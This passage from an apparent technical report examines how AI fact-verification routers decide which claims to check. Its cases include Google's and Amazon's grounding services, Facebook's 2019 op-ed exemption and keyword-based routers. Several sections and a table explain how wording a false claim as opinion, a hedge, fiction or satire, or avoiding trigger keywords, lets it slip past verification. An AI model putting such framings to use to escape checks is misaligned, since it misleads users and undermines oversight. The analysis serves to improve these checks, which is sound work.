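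*VetScore* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It examined 120 randomly chosen passages from answers to veterinary questions, along with the claims its system had drawn from them, and found mostly minor problems in 11 passages and no omissions. The results may be better than those for the company filings because splitting up a passage that consists almost entirely of facts is easier than picking out certain kinds of claim from a long document.

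Many designers still exempt some statements deliberately. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the summaries above Google's search results, uses a prompt that excludes advisory, speculative and subjective statements, as well as claims with unresolved ambiguity. Claimify excludes statements on much the same grounds. But the audit's prompt also instructs the model to extract a specific fact from an otherwise generic sentence, and to give a reason whenever it finds no claims.

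In *NewsBench* (2026), a model first collects everything in the answer that might be verifiable. A filter then removes claims that fail any of four tests, one of which is whether the claim is specific enough to check. This protects against a hasty first decision, but the filter can still remove a vague false claim.

### Google's support score

Google Cloud's commercial grounding check also sorts sentences by whether they need checking, and flags ones like "Here is what I found." as needing no check. Google Cloud says the support score for the whole answer "loosely approximates the fraction of claims" that the reference texts support.

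The answer that scored 0.99 with one exempt sentence consists of that opening and a correct statement of who directed *Titanic*. Another of Google's examples also scores 0.99, but it contains two factual sentences about the film, both checked and supported. The score therefore doesn't show whether the service checked the whole answer or only half of it.

Exempting a sentence like "Here is what I found." is sensible, because counting it as unsupported would lower a good answer's score. But Google's documentation gives only this harmless example of the flag and no rule for when the service applies it, so a developer can't predict which other sentences will be exempt.

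The service treats each sentence as a single claim, so exempting a sentence exempts everything in it. Claimify can remove an opinion from a sentence and keep the fact beside it, but if this service classified a sentence as small talk, a date in that sentence would go unchecked.

A developer can spot this from the response, which includes a flag for each sentence and, with an optional setting, a score for each claim. In Google's example of that setting, the two checked sentences have scores of 0.99 and the exempt one has none. A program that reads only the overall score would miss the difference, because 0.99 means only that the sentences the service chose to check agree closely with the texts the developer supplied.

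### Amazon's untranslated claims

Another reason for leaving out a statement is that it doesn't fit the rules the service is checking against, as with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks. These compare answers with a company's own policies. A developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service turns it into logical rules and a list of variables.

*Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a rule that full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. An employee writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. Language models translate this exchange into values for the rule's variables, and a mathematical solver tests them against the rule. The result is VALID, which in this case means the solver has proved that the reply follows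 from the policy.

The proof covers only what the models translated into logic. The guide illustrates this with the sentence "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy accepts doctor's notes but has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the translation leaves out the word "fake". The solver would then check only the claim that a student has a doctor's note, and the result might be VALID.

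This is worse than a skipped sentence in Google's service, which doesn't change the verdict on the other sentences. The missing detail here is one of the premises, so leaving it out can reverse the verdict on a claim that this service did check. The mathematics is still correct, but it is applied to an incomplete description of the student.

A false statement on a subject outside the policy gets through more simply. AWS states that the service ignores content unrelated to the policy and can't tell whether an answer is off-topic. If the chatbot added to its reply about parental leave that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1950, the service would have no rule to check the date against.

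Amazon does report these gaps. Each result can list untranslated premises and untranslated claims, and the service adds a separate NO_TRANSLATIONS finding whenever either list isn't empty. AWS advises developers to treat both as warning signs. In the doctor's note example, AWS expects the phrase to appear among the untranslated premises.

A developer can easily overlook the warning, though. The service reports its worst finding as the overall result, and the guide ranks five types of finding from worst to best, ending with VALID. NO_TRANSLATIONS is not in that ranking, so if the service follows the ranking as written, an answer with one proven claim and one untranslated claim has the overall result VALID. The name is also ambiguous. According to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, NO_TRANSLATIONS can mean that the service translated none of the text or only part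 of it.

### How a false sentence gets a perfect score

All of these systems can give a good result to an answer they have only partly checked. For example, if a chatbot writes five sentences about the Eiffel Tower, each with one claim, and the router misclassifies the fourth as a remark about feelings, the system can still give the answer a good result without checking that claim.

| Sentence | True or false | Router's decision | Verifier's result |
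|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | True | Check | Supported |
| Work on it began in 1887. | True | Check | Supported |
| It is 330 metres tall. | True | Check | Supported |
| For many Parisians, its opening in 1950 still feels like yesterday. | False | Skip | None |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | True | Check | Supported |

The verifier supported all four claims it received, so the answer scores 100%. If the router had also sent the fourth sentence, the score would be 80%. Wording the false date as a feeling raised the score by 20 points without making the answer more accurate.

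The score still allows a rough calculation of how much might be wrong. If an answer has *N* claims, of which the verifier checks *c* and supports *s*, the published score is *s*/*c*. The share it would support if it checked every claim lies between *s*/*N*, if all the skipped claims fail, and (*s* + *N* − *c*)/*N*, if they all pass. Here the range is 80 to 100%. If the router had skipped half of the claims, the range for a perfect score would be 50 to 100%. But the calculation requires *N*, and a router that misclassifies a claim as an opinion won't count it.

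Researchers have known for some time that such scores reward answers for containing fewer claims, as Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) point out in *TriQua*. VeriScore tries to correct for this by combining the share of supported claims, *P*, with a measure of quantity, *R*:

*F*<sub>1</sub>@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1, and *K* is the typical number of claims in answers of that kind. With *K* = 5, the tower answer has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.8, for a score of 0.89. The formula does impose a penalty, since the score is below 1, but the answer still scores higher when the router skips the false claim. If the verifier had checked and rejected the fourth sentence, *P* would also be 0.8 and the score would fall to 0.80.

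*Beyond Precision* (2026) keeps VeriScore's extractor and adds a test of whether the answer includes the important facts about its subject. An answer that omits the real opening date, 1889, might score lower on that test. A reader could infer from the lower score that something is missing, but not that the answer also contains a false date.

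## How wording makes a factual claim look like opinion or fiction

The false sentence about the tower's opening got past the router because it presented a date as a feeling. Many other constructions can have the same effect. The table below shows the main ones, each applied to the false claim that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1950 (the correct year is 1889).

| Framing | Example | Cue that suggests "not a claim" | What remains to check |
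|---|---|---|---|
| Belief verb | I think the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1950. | "I think" | The date |
| Hedge | The Eiffel Tower may have been finished in 1950. | "may" | Whether the date is possible |
| Evaluation | It's a shame that Paris only finished the Eiffel Tower in 1950. | "a shame" | The date |
| Attribution | Our guide said the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1950. | "Our guide said" | Whether the guide said it and, separately, the date |
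| Open question | Was the Eiffel Tower finished in 1950? | Question mark | Nothing |
| Loaded question | Why did Paris take until 1950 to finish the Eiffel Tower? | Question mark | The date |
| Hypothetical | Imagine visiting the Eiffel Tower when it first opened in 1950. | "Imagine" | The date |
| Fiction | "I was there in 1950, when they finished the Eiffel Tower," said Grandfather. | Dialogue, an invented speaker | The date, if readers take it as real |
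| Satire | The Eiffel Tower, finished in 1950, has asked for a day off. | An absurd main statement | The date, if readers take it as real |

A router that relied on these cues would pass all nine sentences through, which would be correct for the open question but wrong for most of the others.

### Opinions and hedges

Literally, "I think" only reports a belief, but in conversation it usually also makes a tentative factual claim. If a visitor asks when a tower was finished and a guide replies "I think 1950", the guide has answered the question, with some doubt. The visitor will probably remember the date but may well forget that the guide was unsure. The literal meaning matters even less when a chatbot gives this answer, because the user wanted to know about the tower, not what the chatbot believes.

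"I think" can introduce an opinion as well as a factual claim. "The Eiffel Tower is ugly" is an opinion with or without "I think" in front of it, because evidence can't settle it. A router therefore has to classify the statement that follows "I think".

"May" is weaker than "I think", because it commits the speaker only to 1950 being a possible date. Evidence can still refute that claim, since a tower finished in 1889 can't have been finished in 1950. But hedging is often honest. A model ought to express doubt when it is unsure of a date, and treating hedged errors as harshly as confident ones would discourage this. The system should probably check the date whether or not the claim is hedged, and let the hedge affect how strongly it words its warning.

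Someone who says "It's a shame that Paris only finished the Eiffel Tower in 1950" expresses regret, which no evidence could refute, and takes the date for granted. A listener can disagree that it's a shame without noticing the date. Linguists call something that a sentence takes for granted a presupposition. One way to find it is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see what is still implied. Both "It isn't a shame that Paris only finished the tower in 1950" and "Is it a shame that Paris only finished the tower in 1950?" still convey the date.

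### Reports and questions

Attributing a statement to a source produces two claims that need different evidence, one about what the source says and one about whether the statement is true. Someone who writes "According to the travel page, the tower opened in 1950" vouches only for what the page says, but a reader with no reason to doubt the page will probably accept the date as well. A grounding check may settle only the first claim, since it will approve the sentence whenever the page gives that year.

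Sending every such sentence back as false would also be a mistake. "Our guide said 1950, but the tower was finished in 1889" repeats the false date to correct it. Meta's guide for outside fact-checkers, *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024), distinguishes cases by whether the person reporting a claim questions it. It includes a rating for content that implies a false claim without stating it. One example is a television host who broadcasts an interview containing a provably false assertion and neither affirms nor questions it. The same rating covers statistics selected to suggest a false conclusion, even if each number is correct.

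The question "Why did Paris take until 1950 to finish the Eiffel Tower?" presupposes the date, whereas "Was the Eiffel Tower finished in 1950?" leaves it open. People can absorb a presupposed detail without noticing, as Elizabeth Loftus showed in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975). People watched a short film of a car accident, and Loftus asked some of them how fast a car had been going when it passed the barn. The film contained no barn. A week later, 17% of these people said they had seen one, compared with 3% of those whose question hadn't mentioned it.

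Loaded questions also make it harder to extract claims from a chatbot's replies. Suppose a user's question assumes a false date, 1950, and the model replies, "Mainly because two world wars delayed the work." The reply implies the date without repeating it. An extractor that processes only the reply will find a claim about wars and delays, but it needs the user's question to recover the claim about 1950.

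### Hypotheticals, fiction and satire

"If the Eiffel Tower had been finished in 1950, it would have missed the First World War" is sound reasoning. The grammar implies that the tower was not finished in 1950, so the speaker has made no mistake. In "Imagine visiting the Eiffel Tower when it first opened in 1950", the speaker imagines only the visit and presents the opening date as a fact. The words "if" and "imagine" don't indicate which parts of a sentence belong to the imagined situation.

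Fiction raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. John Searle argued in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) that a novelist only pretends to make assertions, and so isn't lying when the events never happened, but that a work of fiction can still contain genuine assertions. A reader of the bedtime story has to guess whether the grandfather's date is one of them.

Readers often pick up facts from fiction. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave people short stories that contained true and false statements about the world, followed by a general knowledge test. People who had read a false statement in a story were more likely to give it as an answer. Reading the stories also made them more likely to believe they had known the "facts" beforehand.

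Role-play is fiction that the user takes part in. Someone might ask a chatbot to act as a tour guide in Paris, and the model might reply, "Welcome to the Eiffel Tower, finished in 1950!" The guide is imaginary, but a user planning a trip could easily rely on what the guide says. The same request might come from someone rehearsing a comedy sketch.

Satire works only if the reader recognises it. Nobody will believe that the Eiffel Tower has asked for a day off, so the main statement in the example is harmless. But the joke doesn't depend on the date, so a reader who gets the joke may still believe the 1950 date. Meta's guide has a separate rating for satire that "a reasonable user would not immediately understand to be satirical". Posts with this rating appear with fact-checkers' articles but get no warning label.

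### Restating a sentence as an objective claim

CheckThat! is a yearly competition in which research teams build tools for different stages of fact-checking. Its organisers assume that subjectively framed sentences can also contain verifiable claims (Alam, Struß et al., 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab*). A fact-checker can assess an objective sentence as it stands, but a subjective one first needs extra processing, such as extracting the claim.

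On this view, the label "subjective" means that a sentence needs more work before anyone can check it. A designer who uses a classifier for subjective sentences as a verification router reverses that meaning, because the router then skips the sentences that need extra work.

Another of the competition's tasks, claim normalisation, is a form of that extra work. Teams receive social media posts, which often mix opinions with rhetorical questions and incomplete information, and turn each one into a short, clear claim. A system could do the same to a model's answer before routing it. The belief verb, evaluation, loaded question and hypothetical in the table would all become essentially the same claim, "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1950", so the router would only have to recognise that plain sentence.

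If the system restates only the sentences that the router has already selected, it never restates the disguised ones. Restating every sentence before routing takes more computation, because a language model has to read them all, including the small talk. Answers in the VeriScore timings averaged 14 sentences, so this could add 14 calls per answer, though one call might handle several sentences.

Restating can also produce claims that nobody made. If a model turns "Was the Eiffel Tower finished in 1950?" into a statement, it attributes a false belief to someone who only asked a question. The same mistake would turn a correction into the error it corrects, or a joke into a factual claim. The verifier would correctly reject the invented claim, and the user would see a warning about something the answer never stated.

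The competition's data could encourage this habit. The organisers collected posts that fact-checkers had already examined and paired each one with a claim. A model trained only on these pairs gets no examples of posts without a claim, so it is unlikely to learn to answer "no claim", as a router often must.

The scoring method is also poorly suited to catching small inventions. The organisers use METEOR, which measures how closely the words of a restated claim match those of a reference version. If the reference is "The Eiffel Tower was finished in 1950", METEOR's original formula gives about 0.86 out of 1 to a restatement that changes the year to 1889, and about 0.97 to "The Eiffel Tower was not finished in 1950", which means the opposite. A tool could therefore score well even if it sometimes reverses the meaning of a claim.

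A restatement can also easily lose a condition. One claim in the competition's material is that US government spending rose by "20-some percent" in two years without the stimulus and by more than 80% with it. If a restatement keeps the 80% but doesn't mention the stimulus, the verifier will judge a stronger claim than the speaker made.

Meta has the same worry. According to its *How fact-checking works* (2025), when fact-checkers rate a post, the company's software adds a notice to identical or almost identical copies. It generally doesn't add notices to posts that make a similar claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing might change whether the claim is true. This avoids wrongly labelling accurate posts, but people can usually avoid an existing notice by rewording the claim. Restatement would catch more reworded copies, but it would also mislabel more accurate posts.

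A designer can reduce the risk by keeping the original sentence beside the restated one and testing whether the restatement follows from the original. HaluGate's explainer already compares an answer with its evidence in this way. Human reviewers can ask whether the original speaker would have to take something back if the restated claim turned out to be false. Someone who wrote "It's a shame that Paris only finished the tower in 1950" would have to, unlike someone who only asked about the date.

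### Do models check opinion-worded claims less well?

The largest comparison so far suggests that verifiers can usefully check opinions, contrary to one argument a designer might make for skipping them. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, collected 61,514 claims in 30 languages, all rated by professional fact-checkers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label each claim by its wording, as a "fact" if it was presented as a verifiable statement and as an "opinion" if it expressed a personal belief, evaluation or subjective interpretation.

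About 60% of the claims, or 37,000, received the opinion label. All of them had already passed a filter that checked whether the text contained enough information to assess its truth. A router that let opinion-worded text skip verification would have missed about three in five claims that fact-checkers had thought worth checking. The proportion in chatbot answers could be very different, since fact-checkers tend to choose statements by politicians and viral posts.

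The labels are fairly reliable. The researchers reviewed 50 by hand and agreed with 48. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, but even if all of those errors were claims wrongly placed in the opinion group, correcting them would still leave about 46% of the claims in that group.

The researchers then asked five language models to label every claim true or false, or give no verdict, and all five did better on opinions.

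| Model | Accuracy on "facts" | Accuracy on "opinions" | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% | 14.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% | 18.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% | 12.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% | 17.7 |

The accuracy figures apparently exclude claims on which a model gave no verdict, since GPT-4o declined to judge 43% of all claims and still reached 73% overall. It judged only about 42% of the full set correctly. Refusals were not consistently related to whether a claim was worded as fact or opinion.

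Saju and colleagues suggest that the models judge claims more by tone, formality and plausibility than by knowledge, and that this works better on opinions. That would be worrying, because someone can change a claim's tone without changing whether it is true. But the models could also score higher on opinions because more of the opinions are false, which would favor a model that tends to answer "false". A model that called every claim false would be right 80% of the time in a group where 80% of claims were false, and 60% of the time where 60% were.

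The comparison also uses different claims, so it can't show what happens when someone adds "I think" to a particular one. Testing the same claim in both wordings would answer that, and the researchers recommend an experiment. The models are old by late-2026 standards and answered from memory, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a current verifier with a search engine would do. The useful result for routing is that thousands of claims worded as opinions had a verdict that fact-checkers could establish, and the models were no worse at reaching it.

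### The Facebook opinion exemption

People make routing decisions too. Facebook's fact-checking programme, which started in 2016, is a well-documented example. Independent organisations reviewed and rated posts, and Facebook showed those rated false to fewer people and added a warning.

On 25 August 2019, the Washington Examiner, a conservative US newspaper, published an op-ed entitled "The great failure of the climate models". It was written by Patrick Michaels and Caleb Rossiter, members of the CO2 Coalition, a group that promotes the benefits of more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Facebook users soon shared the op-ed more than 2,000 times, according to Popular Information's *Facebook creates fact-checking exemption for climate deniers*. Five scientists reviewed it for Climate Feedback, a Facebook partner that is part of Science Feedback, and it was rated "false".

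Science Feedback's *Washington Examiner op-ed cherry-picks data and misleads readers about climate models* reviews the article statement by statement. The op-ed claimed that models had predicted seven times as much warming as observers had measured in part of the tropical atmosphere. One reviewer, who had helped prepare the report the op-ed relied on, put the ratio between 1.5 and 3.3, depending on the dataset. The reviewer agreed that the models ran too warm there, but by much less than the op-ed claimed. The op-ed also claimed that sea level was rising with "no great increase in magnitude", but the reviewers cited research showing that the rise was accelerating.

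The newspaper challenged the rating, but Climate Feedback refused to change it. On 10 September the authors wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complaining of censorship and calling the review "replete with errors and simple differences of opinion". Facebook then removed the label, and the coalition could advertise on the platform again. *Facebook Removed False Label*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that a Facebook spokeswoman confirmed the removal. *Doubling down on climate change and censorship*, which the authors published in the Washington Examiner a year later, gives the same account.

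Few people heard about the decision until June 2020, when Waldman (2020), in *How CO2 boosters’ op-ed slipped by Facebook fact-checkers*, reported the coalition's claim that a "conservative" employee had intervened. Facebook denied this, and its spokesman Andy Stone said that Science Feedback had reversed the rating (Scientific American, *Climate Denial Spreads on Facebook as Scientists Face Restrictions*). Science Feedback and the coalition both said that Facebook had made the decision. Scott Johnson of Science Feedback recalled Facebook's team telling the fact-checkers that the piece "should not be subject to a fact check" and that they should remove the rating. If the fact-checkers removed it on Facebook's instructions, both accounts could be partly true, but the decision would hardly have been Science Feedback's.

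Facebook's description of its rule also changed that summer. *How Facebook Handles Climate Misinformation* (Penney, 2020), a New York Times report republished by the NZ Herald, gives Stone's position that all opinion content, including op-eds, had been exempt from fact-checking since 2016. Facebook, not the fact-checkers, decided what counted as opinion. But in a statement for the same article, Stone said that content based on false facts was eligible for checking "even if it's an op-ed or editorial".

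Facebook took the second position in a letter of 7 August to four US senators, who had asked how it came to treat false information about climate change as opinion. Facebook (2020) wrote that "clear opinion content" was exempt but content that presented false information as opinion was not, and that it had never prohibited its partners from checking climate content. It restated the general rule but did not explain the 2019 decision.

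Critics objected to the exemption itself. John Podesta, who had coordinated climate policy for President Barack Obama, called it a loophole big enough for a truck. Johnson argued that appearing in an opinion section shouldn't exempt false statements from fact-checking. Michaels, a co-author, objected to the fact-checking, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that Facebook was on a "slippery slope" if it intervened in scientific questions on which experts disagreed.

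Fact-checkers had disagreed about what the rule meant. After Facebook clarified it, Poynter (2020), the journalism institute that runs the International Fact-Checking Network, collected their reactions. A reporter at Agência Lupa in Brazil had always considered such op-eds eligible for fact-checking. An editor at ColombiaCheck had thought they were not, and had felt unable to act when a well-known novelist used a newspaper column to spread false information about the coronavirus. Jency Jacob of BOOM in India urged colleagues to check opinions only when writers misuse data to make a false point.

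The clearer rule seems to have had some effect. In April 2021, The Washington Times published another op-ed from the CO2 Coalition, and Climate Feedback reviewed it. The coalition complained in The Washington Times (2021) that Facebook had put a false-content label on the newspaper's post and rejected an advertisement for the article. Meta's 2024 rating guide lists opinion based on false information as an example of partly inaccurate content.

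### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

Meta ended the programme in the United States in April 2025. Engadget's *Meta is entering its post-truth era on Monday* reports the announcement by Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, that there would be no new fact-checks and no fact-checkers there. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, which ordinary users write to add context to posts. Professional fact-checking continued in other countries under the existing rules.

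On 9 September 2026, Meta announced that it was testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America as a step towards replacing the fact-checkers there, though it set no date. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its decisions, objected the next day that notes often rely on the work of fact-checkers and can't replace it, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The report comes from the news agency AFP, which has a stake in the debate as one of Meta's fact-checking partners.

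Community Notes may also reach far fewer false posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that a single fact-checking website had debunked. Wording is only one of many reasons a post might get no note.

In the 2019 case, Facebook exempted the whole article because of its genre, although the disputed sentences were plain statements about measurements, with no "I think" in front of them. In May 2020, fact-checkers labelled a coalition video false in which Michaels told Fox News that climate models were making "systematic dramatic errors". The speaker and subject were the same, but the claim wasn't in an op-ed. A request-level router that lets through any request to "write an opinion piece" would make the same kind of decision as Facebook. A statement-level router might well do better,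 because "seven times as much warming" looks like a factual claim in any genre.

The case does not show how often a classifier would make this mistake. Facebook's staff knew who the authors were, had received a complaint from them, and could weigh the risk of a public dispute, whereas a classifier has only the text. Scientists had also already checked the article when Facebook decided that it needed no check, so there was a published review for journalists to find. A claim exempted in advance would not have such a review.

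### Telling a real opinion from a disguised claim

Defenders of the exemption were reasonably concerned that fact-checkers can be wrong, and that argument, satire and fiction lose much of their value if a checker interrupts them. The consequences were also serious on Facebook, where fewer people saw posts rated false and the company rejected advertisements that contained them. Meta's current rules still tell fact-checkers to leave general opinion and clear satire alone, but *Content fact checkers prioritize* says they should use their judgement about whether a post is "masking false information in the guise of opinion".

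Andrew Dessler, one of the scientists who reviewed the 2019 op-ed, makes that judgement by separating policy choices from matters of fact. He argues in Popular Information that Michaels should be free to say, without a fact-check, that governments should tax carbon, subsidise nuclear power or do nothing about climate change. Claims about whether the earth is warming or whether past models were accurate are matters of fact, whichever section of the newspaper they appear in.

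Dessler's distinction handles opinion well but not fiction, where a sentence can be false and still mislead nobody. Combining it with Meta's "reasonable user" standard for satire gives a test with two questions:

1. After removing the framing, is there a statement about the real world that evidence could settle?
2. Would a reasonable reader, seeing the text where it will appear, take that statement as true?

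If the answer to both questions is yes, the statement should go to the verifier. "The Eiffel Tower is the ugliest building in Paris" fails the first question. A novel set in a world where Germany won the First World War and Paris finished the tower in 1950 fails the second, since readers know the author has changed history on purpose. So does a poem in which the tower has stood "since the dawn of time". The grandfather in the bedtime story passes both, because nothing in the story suggests that its Paris differs from the real one. "It's a shame that Paris only finished the tower in 1950" also passes both, and the system can check the date without judging whether it is a shame.

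For the 2019 op-ed, the test would send the figure of seven times to the verifier, but not the word "failure" in the headline. The authors could still argue about which dataset to use, and a good verifier would report that the answer depends on that choice.

A system can check a statement without interfering with it. For example, it can silently verify a date in a bedtime story and, if the date is wrong, let the model correct it before the parent reads the story. If the check finds no error, the user never knows it happened. A chatbot can therefore reasonably check more opinion-like text than a social media platform that punishes users for false posts.

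The second question is harder for a machine because the answer depends on where the text will appear, and a router usually receives only the text. On a satirical website, the line about the tower's day off is obviously a joke. But if an agent collecting facts about Paris copies only "finished in 1950" from the joke into a travel guide, the absurd half of the sentence is lost, and the reader has no reason to doubt the date.

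## Why keyword rules and small classifiers misroute claims

Looking for particular words takes the least compute of any way to route a text. The vLLM router offers this method alongside its learned classifiers. A developer lists some words and chooses whether the router reports a match when a request contains any, all or none of them. Matching takes less than a millisecond. vLLM Semantic Router's *Keyword Based Routing* guide recommends the method for regulated industries because the same request always gets the same result and an auditor can tell which word caused it.

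Predictability also helps someone who wants to evade the list. Once they find a wording that gets through, it will get through every time.

### Three ways to match a word

The default method looks for exact text. According to *vLLM Semantic Router*, a match must begin and end at word boundaries, so "stock" doesn't match "stocks" unless the developer also lists the plural.

BM25, a formula from search engines, scores the request by how often the listed words appear in it and how rare they are. The router reports a match when the score is above a threshold, 0.1 by default. This suits long lists of words on one topic, but a listed word that isn't in the request adds nothing to the score, and the method misses words with typos.

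Character n-gram matching does. It breaks text into overlapping pieces of three characters and divides the number of pieces two texts share by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The default threshold is 0.4. If the software adds two spaces at each end of a word, as is common, the misspelling "dividnd" shares 7 of 12 distinct three-character pieces with "dividend" and scores 0.58, which is a match. "Stocks" scores 0.5 against "stock". "Stocking" scores 0.42, so a question about a Christmas stocking would also match a finance list that contains "stock".

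The paper describes comparing the keyword with the whole request. That way, even a correctly spelled "urgent" would score only about 0.2 in "I need urgent help with my account", so the software presumably compares the keyword with each word separately.

None of the three methods recognises a different word with the same meaning. For example, "payout" and "dividend" share no three-character sequence. vLLM Semantic Router's newest documentation page on the feature, *Keyword Signal*, recommends keywords when a prompt's wording matters more than covering paraphrases, but paraphrases are a verification router's main difficulty.

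Developers can also use a keyword list to exempt requests from checking, for example those that contain "story" or "poem". A user can avoid checking by leaving out a word that triggers it or adding a word that exempts the request.

### A finance rule that misses its own example

The vLLM Semantic Router version 0.1 guide shows how a financial company might combine keywords with the fact-check classifier. The rule enables verification if the classifier labels a request as needing a check and the request contains "stock", "investment", "portfolio" or "dividend".

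| Sample question | What the guide expects | Contains a keyword? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the current P/E ratio of Apple? | Verification | No |
| Explain investment strategies | No verification | Yes |

A P/E ratio is a company's share price divided by its earnings per share, so the question about Apple concerns a stock and has a definite answer. But the printed rule wouldn't match the question, because it contains none of the four words. N-gram matching wouldn't help, because no word in the question resembles a listed one. The only sample with a keyword is the one that should be exempt under the guide.

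The same guide includes a general rule that verifies any request with the fact-check label. If the developer had installed both rules, the general one would catch the Apple question. Otherwise, the user could receive an unchecked figure.

Better keywords would fix this example, but the rule would still require both conditions to hold. Suppose the classifier catches 92% of the finance questions that need a check, and 90% of those questions contain a keyword. If the two fail independently, the rule catches 0.92 × 0.90 ≈ 83% of them, and the miss rate rises from 8% with the classifier alone to 17%. A third independent condition that holds for 90% would raise it to about 25%.

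The failures may not be independent, but the rule still can't catch more than 90%, the rate of its weaker condition. It could catch as few as 82% if no question fails both conditions. Even at 90%, it misses more than the classifier would alone.

The guide still recommends joining the fact-check signal to a topic signal with AND "for better accuracy", and accuracy may well improve. Suppose 500 of 10,000 requests are finance questions that need a check. The classifier wrongly flags 7% of the other requests, and the topic condition wrongly matches 10% of them.

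| Rule | Missed questions | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 40 | 665 | 93.0% |
| Classifier AND topic | 86 | about 67 | 98.5% |

AND removes nine in ten false alarms but more than doubles the number of missed questions. Accuracy still rises because false alarms far outnumber misses in this traffic, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would welcome the change.

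Version 0.3 still supports such rules, but it also lets developers add up weighted signals, so that strong evidence from one can make up for weak evidence from another. vLLM's sample configuration gives two signals a weight of 0.18 each and escalates a support request if the total reaches 0.45. If the software adds the weighted values and neither signal can exceed 1, the total can't exceed 0.36, so the escalation rule can never match.

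Both mistakes are in samples rather than running systems, but developers copy samples. Version 0.3 also added a way to write tests alongside the rules, and running the guide's questions through the finance rule would have exposed the problem in seconds.

### Learning the source instead of the claim

A learned classifier doesn't depend on a fixed list, and it could in principle identify a P/E ratio as a fact about a stock. However, it learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be what the designer intended, a problem researchers call shortcut learning.

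This may have happened to Sentinel, whose labels seem to depend on which collection each prompt came from. A model can predict such labels correctly by distinguishing trivia questions from story prompts, without learning anything about facts.

In *Less Can be More*, Bell (2025) trained small models to detect sentences containing factual claims, using sentences from three datasets. This work allows a rough estimate of how well a shortcut can work.

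| Dataset | Content | Sentences | Share labelled as claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster | US political debates | 7,976 | 25% |
| PoliClaim | US political speeches | 1,953 | 59% |
| AVeriTeC | Claims examined by fact-checkers | 3,068 | 100% |

A model that recognised only which dataset a sentence came from could answer "no claim" for ClaimBuster and "claim" for the other two, and be right 78.5% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would be right 52% of the time. The best model tested, a version of the small language model BERT, reached 91.7% on sentences kept out of training. It must have learned something beyond the style of each dataset, but that score doesn't show how much.

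Bell then tried the same models on 911 tweets, of which 63% contained a claim. BERT's accuracy fell to 63.3%, about what it would have scored by labelling every tweet a claim. ModernBERT, the model Sentinel was built on, found every claim but correctly classified only about six of the 337 tweets without one. A router that behaved like this would send almost every tweet for verification.

Different training data could easily produce the opposite errors. These models learned from one dataset that contained only claims, which may have led them to treat unfamiliar text as a claim. A router whose "no check" examples are stories and casual requests might instead treat unfamiliar casual text as needing no check, and so miss claims that need checking.

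Testing on an unfamiliar source, as Bell did, can reveal a shortcut, and so can varying a request's genre and factual content separately.

| | Calls for a fact | Calls for no fact |
|---|---|---|
| Question | When was the Eiffel Tower finished? | What should I name my cat? |
| Creative request | Write a rhyme that gives the year the Eiffel Tower was finished. | Write a rhyme about a sleepy cat. |

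A router that has learned to sort requests by genre will send both questions to verification and neither rhyme, so it will misroute half of these requests. One that has learned to recognise a need for facts will route all four correctly. Ordinary test sets rarely reveal this difference because they contain mostly requests like the tower question and the cat rhyme, which both routers handle correctly.

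Liu and colleagues describe how verifiers trained on FEVER, a large collection of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, learned to associate phrases such as "did not" with particular verdicts. A balanced version of the test pairs each claim with one text that supports it and another that refutes it, so the claim's wording no longer gives away the answer. Three verifiers that had scored above 80% scored below 60% on the balanced version. BERT regained more than 7.5 points when training gave less weight to the most biased examples, but this was much less than it had lost.

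### How well classifiers separate subjective from objective sentences

The 2025 CheckThat! competition asked teams to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*). This isn't quite a router's task, but many routers rely on a similar distinction. Each system's score was the average of its F1 scores for the two labels, so a system couldn't do well by getting only the more common label right.

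| Language | Training data supplied | Best score | Organisers' simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | 0.852 | 0.696 |
| Romanian | No | 0.813 | 0.646 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.810 | 0.694 |
| English | Yes | 0.805 | 0.537 |
| Polish | No | 0.692 | 0.572 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.688 | 0.513 |
| Ukrainian | No | 0.642 | 0.630 |
| Greek | No | 0.507 | 0.416 |

The overview's abstract swaps the Greek and Ukrainian limits, but the detailed results agree with this table. The Greek score is very poor. Of the 284 Greek test sentences, 236 were objective, so a program that labelled everything objective would have scored 0.454. Only five of the 13 teams clearly beat that score.

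Strong results in English did not guarantee strong results in other languages. One team's better English entry came second, with a score of 0.796, but the team finished last in all four languages for which the organisers supplied no training data. A developer who tests a router only in English could therefore badly misjudge how well it works in other languages.

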